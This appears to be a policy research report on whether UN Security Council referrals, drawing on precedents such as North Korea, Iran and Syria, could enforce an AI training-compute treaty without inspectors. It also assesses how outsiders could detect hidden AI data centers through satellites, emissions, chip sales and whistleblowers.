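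Those ranges are wide, with the team's highest estimate of the number of workers nearly three times its lowest. The team uses information from its member governments and open sources, and it acknowledges that it cannot independently verify all the media reports it uses. This uncertainty matters less for the labour ban than it would for a compute limit, because one worker earning money abroad is already a violation.

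Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says that some Council members appear to feel the team lacks the authority of a body the Council itself appointed, and suggests that the team recruit more countries and explain its methods better. Nearly all the workers are in China and Russia, which are not members of the team. The team notified 35 countries before publishing its report and urged those it named to investigate, but it cannot compel them. North Korea called the report illegal and said that no third party may investigate its dealings with other countries, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026).

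The team's members can still act on its findings through their own laws. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reported that in late October 2026 the eleven states and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber operations and overseas workers. The 1718 Committee still has no panel, and in August 2026 it had no chair either, because Council members could not agree on who should lead which committee.

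The MSMT may be a more useful model than the panel for a compute limit without inspectors. Governments that already watch chip shipments and data centers could pool what they know without the Council's approval, and they could impose national sanctions based on their findings. The findings would persuade friendly governments, but the accused state and its allies would dismiss them.

### Iran's slow referral and quick sanctions

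In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed undeclared nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The IAEA asked Iran about them the next month. When the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited in February 2003, Iran admitted that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant.

The Board then waited three years while Britain, France and Germany tried to negotiate a settlement. Iran cooperated in part. Many governments feared that a formal finding of non-compliance would lead to a repeat of the Iraq war, and ElBaradei also opposed such a finding. In September 2005 the Board found Iran non-compliant by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but China and Russia objected to a proposal to report Iran to the Council, and the Board dropped it. Iran then rejected a Russian offer to enrich its uranium jointly in Russia and began removing IAEA seals from its equipment. In February 2006 the Board voted 27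 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council.

An international commission on non-proliferation later criticised the delay, which it put at nearly three years, for endangering the credibility of the IAEA's findings. It wanted the agency to make technical judgements and leave the political ones to the Council. An article published by the Arms Control Association argues that this criticism is unwarranted because the IAEA's statute requires the Board to judge more than technical facts. The delay gave both the negotiators and Iran more time, and a similar delay would do much more damage to a compute limit.

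The Council moved fairly quickly once it had the case. It issued a statement in March 2006. In July it gave Iran a month to suspend enrichment, and in December it imposed sanctions. Iran responded to the referral by ending its voluntary application of the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access. But it stayed in the NPT and still admitted inspectors under its basic safeguards agreement.

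Iran is the best result in the nuclear record. It was the only country on which the Council imposed new sanctions within a year of a referral without a war or a bomb test to prompt them. Even so, the first sanctions came four years and four months after Natanz was publicly exposed, which is long enough for better algorithms to make a compute threshold badly out of date.

### Syria's bombed reactor

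In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert. The IAEA later received information that it had been a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared before building it. Inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of chemically processed uranium. Members of the IAEA's Board disagreed about what to do next. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and in June of that year the Board reported Syria to the UN Security Council.

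The Council adopted no resolution. In October Syria offered conditional access to the bombed site but would not discuss visits to other places the inspectors wanted to see. UNIDIR records no further progress.

Some former officials blamed the IAEA for sending a weak case, because it had never demanded a special inspection. Heinonen, who had led the Syria investigation, thought demanding one would have made the case clearer. Another expert, Bruno Pellaud, said a Syrian refusal would have given the referral much more substance, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*. The criticism is fair, but a special inspection might not have changed the outcome. North Korea refused one in 1993, and the Council still imposed no sanctions. Israel had also already destroyed the Syrian reactor, so Council members had little reason to hurry.

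### Syria's chemical weapons and the veto of 2017

The evidence was stronger in the chemical weapons case. A joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical weapons treaty, had investigated attacks in Syria and attributed some to government forces. In February 2017 Western governments put a sanctions resolution to a vote. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council vetoes undermine accountability for chemical weapons use in Syria*, the resolution would have banned sales of arms and of chemicals intended for weapons, and set up a sanctions committee and an expert panel. An annex named 21 Syrian people, companies and organisations to sanction.

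The resolution got nine votes, the minimum needed to pass, but Russia and China vetoed it. Bolivia also voted against it. The United Nations' *Double Veto Prevents Security Council from Adopting Draft Resolution* records abstentions by Egypt, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

China's ambassador called sanctions premature because the investigators had not finished. Russia argued that sanctions would undermine the ongoing peace talks in Geneva, according to SBS's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on Syria sanctions*. Both countries could make these arguments without showing that the findings were wrong. A country could make China's argument in almost any AI case, because a body that monitors data centers never finishes its work.

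Five weeks later, on 4 April, a suspected chemical attack hit the town of Khan Shaykhun. A new resolution would have condemned the attack and called on Syria to cooperate with an investigation, without imposing sanctions. It got ten votes, but Russia vetoed it too, UN News reported in *Russia blocks Security Council action on reported use of chemical weapons* (2017).

### A biological weapons complaint with no inspectorate behind it

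Russia's 2022 complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention comes closest to testing the Miotti–Wasil procedure. Russia alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The convention's members discussed the allegations at a special meeting in September but reached no consensus on whether they had merit, according to The Trench. On 24 October Russia wrote to the UN Security Council under Article VI, complaining that the United States and Ukraine had not given the "necessary explanations".

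The complaint came with a 310-page document. Russia proposed a commission of all fifteen Council members, which would have had four weeks to investigate and report by 30 November, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022).

The Council voted on 2 November, nine days after the letter. Russia and China voted for the commission, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained. The proposal failed because it lacked nine votes in favour, as Espreso's *UN Security Council rejects Russia call for biological weapons probe* (2022) notes, so the three Western members did not need their vetoes.

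The New Daily's *UN denies Russian bid for bioweapons probe* (2022) linked the result to the Council's distrust of Russia since the invasion of Ukraine that February. A more trusted accuser would probably have won more votes. But the ten members who abstained also had no neutral body to ask and had seen the convention's own members fail to agree, and it is impossible to tell from one vote how much each factor mattered. Still, theვote shows that a treaty without inspectors can leave an accuser unable to get even an investigation, let alone sanctions.

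### Evidence, protectors and timing

Few of these failures were due to weak evidence. UNIDIR found that no member state openly challenged the IAEA's technical findings in any of the eight cases, even when governments disagreed about how to respond. North Korea in 1993 and Syria in 2017 escaped sanctions despite strong evidence, while the Security Council acted against Iraq before inspectors had found anything.

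Good evidence seems to persuade the elected members. The 2017 resolution on Syria, backed by investigators' findings, got nine votes, while Russia's complaint got two. The comparison is rough because the accusers differed as well as the evidence. Outsiders can also provide the first lead. Routine inspections exposed only North Korea and Egypt, and the tips about Iran and Syria came from elsewhere. But inspectors then visited both Iran and Syria, and under a compute limit without inspectors, no such visit would follow a tip.

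Protection by a permanent member of the Security Council explains more of these outcomes. China weakened the response to North Korea in 1993, Russia and China shielded Syria in 2017, and one of the accused in 2022 was the United States, itself a permanent member. No permanent member protected Iraq in 1991, when all five co-sponsored the Board's resolution against it.

Countries that protect the accused can also stop doing so. China allowed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, and China and Russia both allowed them on Iran that year after resisting a referral in 2005. In both cases the accused had just openly done something that made it harder to defend. North Korea had set off a nuclear explosion, and Iran had turned down Russia's compromise, removed the seals and ignored the Council's deadline.

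A secret training run does not embarrass a protector in this way, because it causes no explosion and, without inspectors, there are no seals to break. The nearest equivalent would be the release of the finished model, or an accident or attack involving it, which would come too late to stop the training.

A government tempted to cheat could look at these cases to see how the Council responded to earlier violations. UNIDIR warns that slow or missing responses could lead some states to believe that enforcement is too weak to discourage a nuclear programme. A government with an ally among the permanent members would have particular reason to think so. These cases cannot show how many governments obeyed the rules because they feared a referral, since states that comply are not referred to the Council.

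## What did the Iran case of 2025 and 2026 show?

Iran came before the Security Council again in 2025, this time after inspectors had lost access to its main nuclear sites. Governments used snapback for the first time. This is the closest any recent case has come to testing a referral without inspectors, though two rounds of war make the results hard to interpret.

### Sanctions first, referral a year later

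The IAEA's Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, and the agency had spent years seeking an explanation (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The Board had a duty to report its finding to the UN Security Council but put this off. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, and the United States soon joined in. Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Before the attacks, the IAEA had estimated the stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of up to 60 percent purity, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

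On 28 August Britain, France and Germany notified the Council that Iran was in serious breach of the 2015 nuclear deal. Their notice started the 30-day snapback period. On 19 September a resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief failed without a veto, with only four members in favour and nine against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later China and Russia proposed extending the deal by six months, but only Algeria and Pakistan voted with them, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. In the view of the UN Secretariat (the organisation's permanent staff), the old sanctions came back into force on 27 September.

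The Board deferred the referral again that September and in March 2026. It passed new resolutions on Iran in November 2025 and June 2026 but still did not refer the case. The joint statement published by the UK government acknowledges that waiting did not improve Iran's cooperation.

A wider war began in February 2026, when Israel and the United States struck Iran together. Iran retaliated across the region and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June the two sides signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement. The deadline passed on 17 August without one, and by September the United States and Iran were exchanging fire again, Arab News reported. Iran did not let inspectors into any nuclear facility over the summer. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council.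 Russia, China and Niger voted against.

The referral came 454 days after the finding. A developer that needed twelve days for a forbidden training run, as in the example at the start, could have completed 37 such runs in that time. The three European governments needed only a letter and 30 days to bring back sanctions, and did so almost a year before the Board's referral.

So the referral did not produce the sanctions, and it is hard to see what it added to them. Its sponsors said it served "one narrow purpose", to fulfil the Board's legal duty, and noted that the Council already received the IAEA's reports on Iran. Murphy thought the Council unlikely to act because Russia and China could veto any proposal. Eight days later they vetoed one that would only have kept a panel of experts going.

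### Two readings of one resolution

Russia and China say that snapback never happened. Before the vote in September 2025, Russia argued that the three European governments had no legal, political or procedural grounds for snapback and called them "chronic violators". It also said they had skipped a dispute procedure that had to come first (Security Council Report, 2025).

The two countries also base an argument on the expiry date of Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal and was due to expire on 18 October 2025. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that the resolution had expired on that day and that the Council had "ended its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue", as quoted in the Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’*. On this view, the UN sanctions on Iran have permanently ended, and the Council cannot put the subject on its agenda.

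Britain told the Security Council in June 2026 that it had triggered snapback "in full accordance" with Resolution 2231 because of Iran's "significant non-performance". According to a United Nations transcript, it said the process was complete by 28 September 2025 and six earlier resolutions were back in force. Britain, France and Germany accept that the paragraphs of Resolution 2231 that had suspended the sanctions have expired, but not that the rest of it has.

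The argument about dates depends on the one about procedure, because if snapback was valid, the sanctions had already returned three weeks before the expiry date. The European reading seems to fit the resolution better, since a participant's own belief in a serious breach was enough to start the process. Russia's best argument is that the dispute procedure was skipped. Most Council members and the Secretariat side with the Europeans, but they cannot make Russia or China apply the sanctions.

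Neither of these objections concerns how much uranium Iran enriched. Under snapback, the accusers didn't have to prove their case, but Iran's allies could also dispute the procedure instead of discussing the evidence. They could do the same for a country accused of an illegal training run.

### A committee that has not met since its revival

In 2006, the Council created a committee under Resolution 1737 to run the Iran sanctions. The Europeans and the United States hold that snapback revived this 1737 Committee and its panel of experts. Mehr News' *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions* reported that Russia calls the committee "illegitimate". In March 2026, Russia and China jointly said that the Council could not re-establish it.

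Snapback restored the sanctions despite Russia and China, but administering them required a series of new decisions, nearly all of which needed the two countries' consent. The table shows the situation as of late September 2026.

| Task | What it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the sanctions | No new decision | Restored in September 2025, according to the Secretariat |
| Hold a Council briefing on the committee | Nine votes | Held in March, June and September 2026 |
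| Allow exemptions from the asset freeze | No objection in the committee | 13 requests allowed by June |
| Appoint a chair | Agreement of all fifteen members | No chair |
| Update the sanctions list | Consensus | Blocked |
| Appoint the panel's experts | Consensus | Eight candidates rejected |
| Send quarterly reports to the Council | Consensus | Blocked |
| Renew the panel's mandate | Nine votes and no veto | Vetoed |

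The committee did not meet in the year after its supposed revival, but it did handle some business in writing. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem by describing it as unable to do any work. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee received 13 requests to exempt payments or property from the asset freeze and objected to none. Each time, China and Russia apparently wrote that they did not recognise the committee. The committee could therefore loosen the sanctions in individual cases, but it could not add a new smuggler or front company to its list.

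The lack of a committee chair did not stop the Council from meeting on Iran. In March 2026 the United States, which held the Council's monthly presidency, took on the chair's duties and drafted a report. China and Russia objected to the draft. They also blocked the Council's programme of work for the month because it included a briefing on the committee. The United States won a procedural vote and held the briefing anyway. Colombia did much the same in June, and France in September. These meetings kept Iran on the agenda, but the members mostly repeated their positions.

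The United States then proposed extending the panel's mandate to September 2027. Russia and China vetoed the draft on 17 September 2026, when eleven members voted for it and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The mandate was due to expire on 26 September, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Britain's ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, told the General Assembly on 1 October that the panel would no longer operate, according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). The revived panel had never started work, because the committee had not approved any experts for it.

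Jennifer Locetta, an American ambassador at the UN, said that Russia and China wanted to hide their own dealings with Iran. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, suspects the same and compares the veto with Russia's closure of the North Korea panel. But she notes that nobody disputed the legality of the North Korea sanctions, whereas Russia and China deny that the Iran sanctions exist. That position would make it hard for them to vote for experts to monitor the sanctions, even if they had nothing to hide.

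Some members looked for ways around the veto. In June Liberia proposed that UN staff temporarily report on the sanctions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. After the September vote France said it would study how to keep the sanctions enforced. According to Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions*, one option was a monitoring team of willing governments, like the one for North Korea. Such a team could publish evidence of violations but could not add anyone to the UN's sanctions list.

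Drafters of an AI sanctions resolution with a snapback clause could learn from this by naming a default chair, attaching a list of companies in advance, and keeping the panel of experts running until the Council voted to close it. A permanent member could then use its veto to keep the panel open. But the permanent members would have to give up even more of their power than in 2015, and they have now seen how snapback can be used against a country they want to protect.

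### How one dispute held up every other committee

The Council's subsidiary bodies include its sanctions committees and several working groups. Elected members usually chair them, but all fifteen Council members have to agree on who gets which post. In 2025 they did not agree until late May, and in 2026 they had still not agreed by mid-September.

This is the longest gap since the Council began recording the appointments in 1979, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Security Council Report's director, Shamala Kandiah Thompson, told Council members in August that the main cause was the dispute over who should lead the Iran committee. The members normally settle the posts as a package. Russia and China presumably cannot accept a package that includes a chair for a committee they say does not exist, and the Western members do not want a package without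 one.

Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, told Massoud in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that the deadlock was Russia's retaliation, with China's implicit support, against the rest of the Council for restoring sanctions on Iran. Russia's ambassador instead blamed Western members for refusing to reconsider old sanctions, such as those on North Korea and Sudan. Both accounts could be true, since a country could also use a deadlock to seek concessions on other sanctions.

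Successive Council presidents have served as caretakers, but many of the bodies have not worked at full capacity. For example, the working group on children and armed conflict has built up a backlog of country reports because it cannot adopt conclusions, according to Gungor (2026). The delay may also make incoming members wait for their 2027 and 2028 posts. Thompson suggested filling the undisputed posts separately. The ten elected members complained in a letter to the Council's president on 30 July, then complained publicly in August, together with the five countries due to join in 2027.

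It is unclear whether members had agreed on any chairs by December. On 5 December, UN secretary-general António Guterres called the Council "paralysed" when discussing wars involving permanent members and the failure to choose his successor, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026). The article does not mention the chairs.

A government thinking of forcing through sanctions over a training run would have to consider the effect on the Council's other work. The Council might give less attention to the problems of countries with no interest in AI, such as a war or an arms embargo next door. That gives the elected members a reason to discourage the accuser, even if they believe the accusation.

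### Who applies the restored sanctions

The restored sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, ban arms deals with Iran and penalise work on its ballistic missiles. The Secretariat has put the sanctions list back online. The European Union reinstated its own nuclear-related sanctions on 29 September 2025. According to a United Nations transcript, France told the Council in March that countries from several regions had begun applying the UN measures again, and cited their exemption requests as evidence. This is reasonable evidence, because a government that thought the sanctions were void would not need to ask for an exemption.

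But many of these governments were already sanctioning Iran. Kenyon notes that Britain and the EU kept their restrictions when some of the UN's lapsed in October 2023, and that the United States had stricter ones. Much of the extra pressure would have had to come from countries that still traded freely with Iran, and Russia and China do not consider themselves bound. According to VOA, the American government says that Russia has repeatedly acquired Iranian ballistic missiles and supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, both in breach of the old resolutions. No UN investigators are checking such claims, because no panel is at work.

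### Old samples and a new war

Iran's accusers had much better evidence than anyone would have under a compute limit without inspectors. The finding of June 2025 rested on samples that inspectors had collected years earlier, when they could still enter the sites. Inspectors had also measured Iran's uranium stockpile before the war, so everyone knew roughly how much was missing. The IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms of the most highly enriched material is still at one site. If no inspector had ever counted a country's AI chips, no one would have a starting figure like this.

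Iran also had a legal duty to admit inspectors, so shutting them out was a further breach. It strengthened the case against Iran because nobody needed intelligence to prove it. Under an AI treaty that does not provide for inspection, a government can keep its data centers closed without breaking any rule, so an accuser could not cite the lack of access as a breach.

It is much harder to judge whether the threat of sanctions restrained Iran, because Iran was already suffering much of the punishment before it broke the deal's limits. The United States had left the deal in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions while Iran was still complying. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, despite the threat of snapback, which had been available since 2015. By September 2025 it held 48 times the permitted amount of enriched uranium, according to a statement by the three European governments that Kenyon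 quotes.

There is one hint that the threat had some effect. On 9 September 2025, twelve days after the European letter, Iran signed an agreement with the IAEA in Cairo, and China and Russia welcomed it in their failed proposal for an extension, according to Iran Watch's *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the UN Security Council vote* (2025). The deadline may have helped bring the agreement about. But Israel and the United States had also bombed Iran three months earlier, and a year later inspectors still could not visit its nuclear facilities.

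Iranian officials had warned that snapback might lead Iran to leave the NPT. It apparently did not leave, since the IAEA's Board was still treating it as bound by the treaty a year later. Iran has cited security concerns for refusing to admit inspectors. Locetta rejected this explanation because IAEA inspectors have worked in Ukraine throughout the war. China blamed the whole crisis on American strikes and pressure. Nobody can tell from this record how Iran would have responded to sanctions alone.

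The same problem could arise with data centers. At least one draft AI treaty allows military strikes on hardware as well as an appeal to the Council. A government that fears such strikes has a reason to hide its chips and turn inspectors away even if it has done nothing wrong, because their reports could help an enemy choose targets.

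## Who would know of a violation if no one inspects?

Iran's accusers could draw on years of measurements by nuclear inspectors. Without inspectors, the first sign of a forbidden training run would have to come from a satellite image, a sales record, an intercepted message or somebody inside the project. Outsiders can find large AI data centers this way, but they can rarely find out what the chips inside computed, which is what a compute limit restricts.

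### What a data center shows from outside

Epoch AI, an American research group, keeps a public database of AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, staff start from news reports and satellite pictures and look for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They count and measure the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much power the computers use. They then work out which chips the owner has probably been buying and use the power figure to estimate how many there are.

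These power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about four times in five. The errors are larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

On 3 December 2026 the database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The staff concentrate on big sites and mostly on the United States, where developers often file detailed permits, so the rest is not necessarily secret. Even at a site they know well, they sometimes can't tell who is using the chips, which an accuser would need to know to blame a particular company or government.

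The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total performance) and 170 megawatts. At half their peak speed, the site's chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours. Even with every detail of the site correct, an analyst would know only that it could break a 10^24 FLOP limit six times a day, not whether it had ever done so.

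Exhaust gases can show whether a site is running. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, studied Colossus 2, a data center in Memphis with about 770,000 chips and its own gas-fired power plant nearby. They used a NASA satellite instrument that measures nitrogen dioxide over the United States every hour. They averaged two weeks of readings at a time, subtracted the city's earlier pollution, and first detected a plume in December 2025. After February 2026 the plant emitted about 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour, about 19 times what they expected from its permit. The permit covers permanent turbines with pollution controls, but the operator was still relying on temporary turbines, mostly without controls.

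This is a real case in which outsiders measured a data center's emissions from orbit and compared them with a legal document. The method worked only because the emissions were far above the expected level, at which it would have detected nothing. The researchers also calibrated their readings against sensors at seven American power plants, and a secretive government might not publish such data. The plume shows only that the turbines are burning gas.

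### Sales records, intercepts, people and published models

Other sources get closer to the computation itself, but each has its own gap.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A large building with data center cooling and power | What the chips are running |
| Power, heat and exhaust | Roughly how hard a site is working | Which model it is training, or the FLOP count |
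| Chip sales and shipping records | Who bought how many chips | Where every chip is now, or its use |
| Intercepted messages and stolen files | Possibly the run itself, with its size | Anything the spies failed to reach |
| Defectors and whistleblowers | What the project is for and who ordered it | Anything that person never saw |
| Published models | That training took place, and often its rough size | Models that the developer keeps secret |

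Sales records show fairly well which companies own AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI figures that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That would limit the size of any hidden cluster, but a million chips is still a hundred times what the company on the army base had in the earlier example.

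Chip ownership is also weak evidence of how the chips are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs something like a know-your-customer scheme, in which suppliers identify their users, to learn how buyers get around its existing chip rules. ChinaTalk hopes that officials already have a credible secret estimate of China's compute. A secret estimate would help Washington decide whom to suspect, but it would not persuade the other members of the Security Council.

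Analysts can estimate how much computation went into training a published model. They usually multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, over three times the limit in the drafts. Anyone who downloads the model can check the parameters, but must rely on the developer for the token count. A developer hiding a violation would presumably not publish the parameters or the token count.

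Intercepts and stolen files could in principle reveal everything, including the FLOP count. But as Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a government may keep quiet about a violation because revealing what it knows could expose how it found out. If it makes a referral but withholds the evidence, other governments must take its summary on trust.

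Technology may make violations harder to detect. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical spying easier but also spread disinformation and noise, so human sources will matter more. That seems plausible for a training run, since a forged file can look just like a real one and an engineer can explain what a file is.

### How small a cluster could outsiders miss?

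Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest data center that can practically be detected at about 10,000 H100s, which draw 10 megawatts. The figure comes from a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that looks for data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling plant at a 10-megawatt site is conspicuously large for the building, while at one megawatt it looks like the equipment on a hospital or a supermarket.

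The table shows these sizes and how long each cluster would need for a run of 10^24 FLOP, assuming the speed per chip used in the earlier examples.

| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | From outside, if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Hard to tell from ordinary buildings |
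| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | No distinctive feature |

The Miotti–Wasil draft and the draft by Scher and colleagues both set a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which is far too low for violations to be detected remotely. A cluster a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably detect could exceed it in under two weeks.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single analysis using public data, so intelligence agencies may do better. But deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the largest of these would be difficult to hide. Electricity records are of limited help because an outsider needs the utility's cooperation to see them. A hidden site would also be hard to distinguish from the 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and from cryptocurrency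 mines and factories whose power use is just as steady.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more pessimistic about detection in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and judge that a state could probably hide a site of that size. They also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over several sites, so that no single site has to be large. They would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings.

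As AI progresses, the site that outsiders would have to find gets even smaller. Scher and Thiergart note that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, in addition to the threefold yearly saving from better algorithms. If both trends continue, the electricity needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 4.8 a year. A model that needs a 100-megawatt site today could then be trained in the same time with 21 megawatts after one year, 4 after two and 0.9 after three. Drafters can lower the FLOP threshold to keep up, but the treaty then covers more and more clusters that outsiders cannot find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden chips to fail before the other two tasks they examine, controlling new chips and supervising known ones.

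### What the verification studies make of intelligence alone

None of the main studies concludes that national technical means would be enough. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) found them a valuable starting point for spotting large infrastructure and odd patterns in energy use, imports and payments, but weak against violations in software and determined concealment. Wasil had co-drafted the 2023 treaty, which relies almost entirely on these means.

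Harack and colleagues, in their report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, conclude that unilateral verification alone "cannot reliably verify compliance with AI regulation". The same chips can be used to forecast the weather, serve customers or train a forbidden model, so an accurate chip count does not show what the chips were used for. The report rates rules on data center computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious work on monitoring equipment and procedures, which the monitored state would have to accept.

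Cold War history partly supports the opposite view. Harack and colleagues note that governments verified every nuclear arms agreement before 1987 with their own national means. But those agreements mostly limited things like missile launchers, which analysts can count in satellite photographs. An equivalent AI treaty would limit buildings or chips rather than training runs.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more willing to give national intelligence a serious role. They describe six layers of verification, each of which might catch violations by itself if fully developed. Three use technology in or near the chips, and the others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They expect intelligence to work without the accused state's cooperation, but call its effectiveness unclear. They leave satellite images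 and public information out of the six and treat them only as supplements, because a determined violator could get around them.

These are mostly judgements from published literature and expert interviews. No study reports an exercise in which one government hid a cluster and another tried to find it, so nobody outside the intelligence agencies has a measured detection rate. The researchers could be too pessimistic about detection, particularly for a project that needs many suppliers.

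### Why capabilities are harder to watch than compute

A restriction on capabilities rather than compute leaves outsiders with nothing they can hope to count. A government can prove it has a dangerous model by demonstrating it, as Harack and colleagues point out, but it is very hard to prove that no such model exists anywhere in the country. The developer may also have made the model by modifying an old, legal one, using far less compute than a full training run.

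Research leaves even less visible evidence. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports a study which found that developers had used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to find about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

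Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a team that wants to advance frontier AI eventually has to test its ideas at scale, where outsiders have a better chance of noticing. Enforcers could apply a compute limit to these large tests if anyone could detect them, but the early research would still go on out of sight.

### Natanz, Dimona and a banned gas

Outsiders have exposed secret programmes before. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz site at a press conference in Washington. It gave the right location but described the site as a plant for producing nuclear fuel. That December, American analysts using commercial satellite pictures suggested that the site was for enriching uranium with centrifuges, which Iran admitted two months later. It took the exiles' report, the satellite pictures and a visit by inspectors to establish what the site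 was. An AI treaty without inspectors would have, at best, reports from exiles and satellite pictures.

Mordechai Vanunu could explain his site himself because he had been a technician at Dimona, Israel's secret nuclear complex. He took about 60 photographs inside it. The *Sunday Times* asked nuclear scientists to check his account before publishing it in October 1986. They concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear warheads, far more than most outsiders had thought. Before the story appeared, Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

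Vanunu's case is the best argument for insiders as a source. He was a fairly junior employee, yet he supplied details that years of overhead photography had not. The equivalent in an AI project would be an engineer who copied the training logs. Vanunu did not expose a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Israel had never joined it, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions.

The most encouraging precedent concerns CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the atmosphere had been falling more slowly since 2012 than it should have, which implied about 13,000 tonnes a year of new emissions. Investigators from a campaign group then found Chinese factories using the gas to make insulating foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues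 used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell sharply.

Scientists could make those atmospheric measurements without access to China, and others could repeat them. That made the accusation much harder to dismiss than one based on a classified satellite picture. But it still took about six years to notice the breach and another year to locate much of it. CFC-11 also stays in the air for decades, whereas a training run releases nothing that scientists at a distant station could identify as computation.

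### The Soviet secret and the Iraqi mistake

The Soviet Union hid a much bigger breach. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and expanded its germ weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected the truth, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that explanation plausible.

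Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Biological Weapons Convention had by then been in force for 14 years. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

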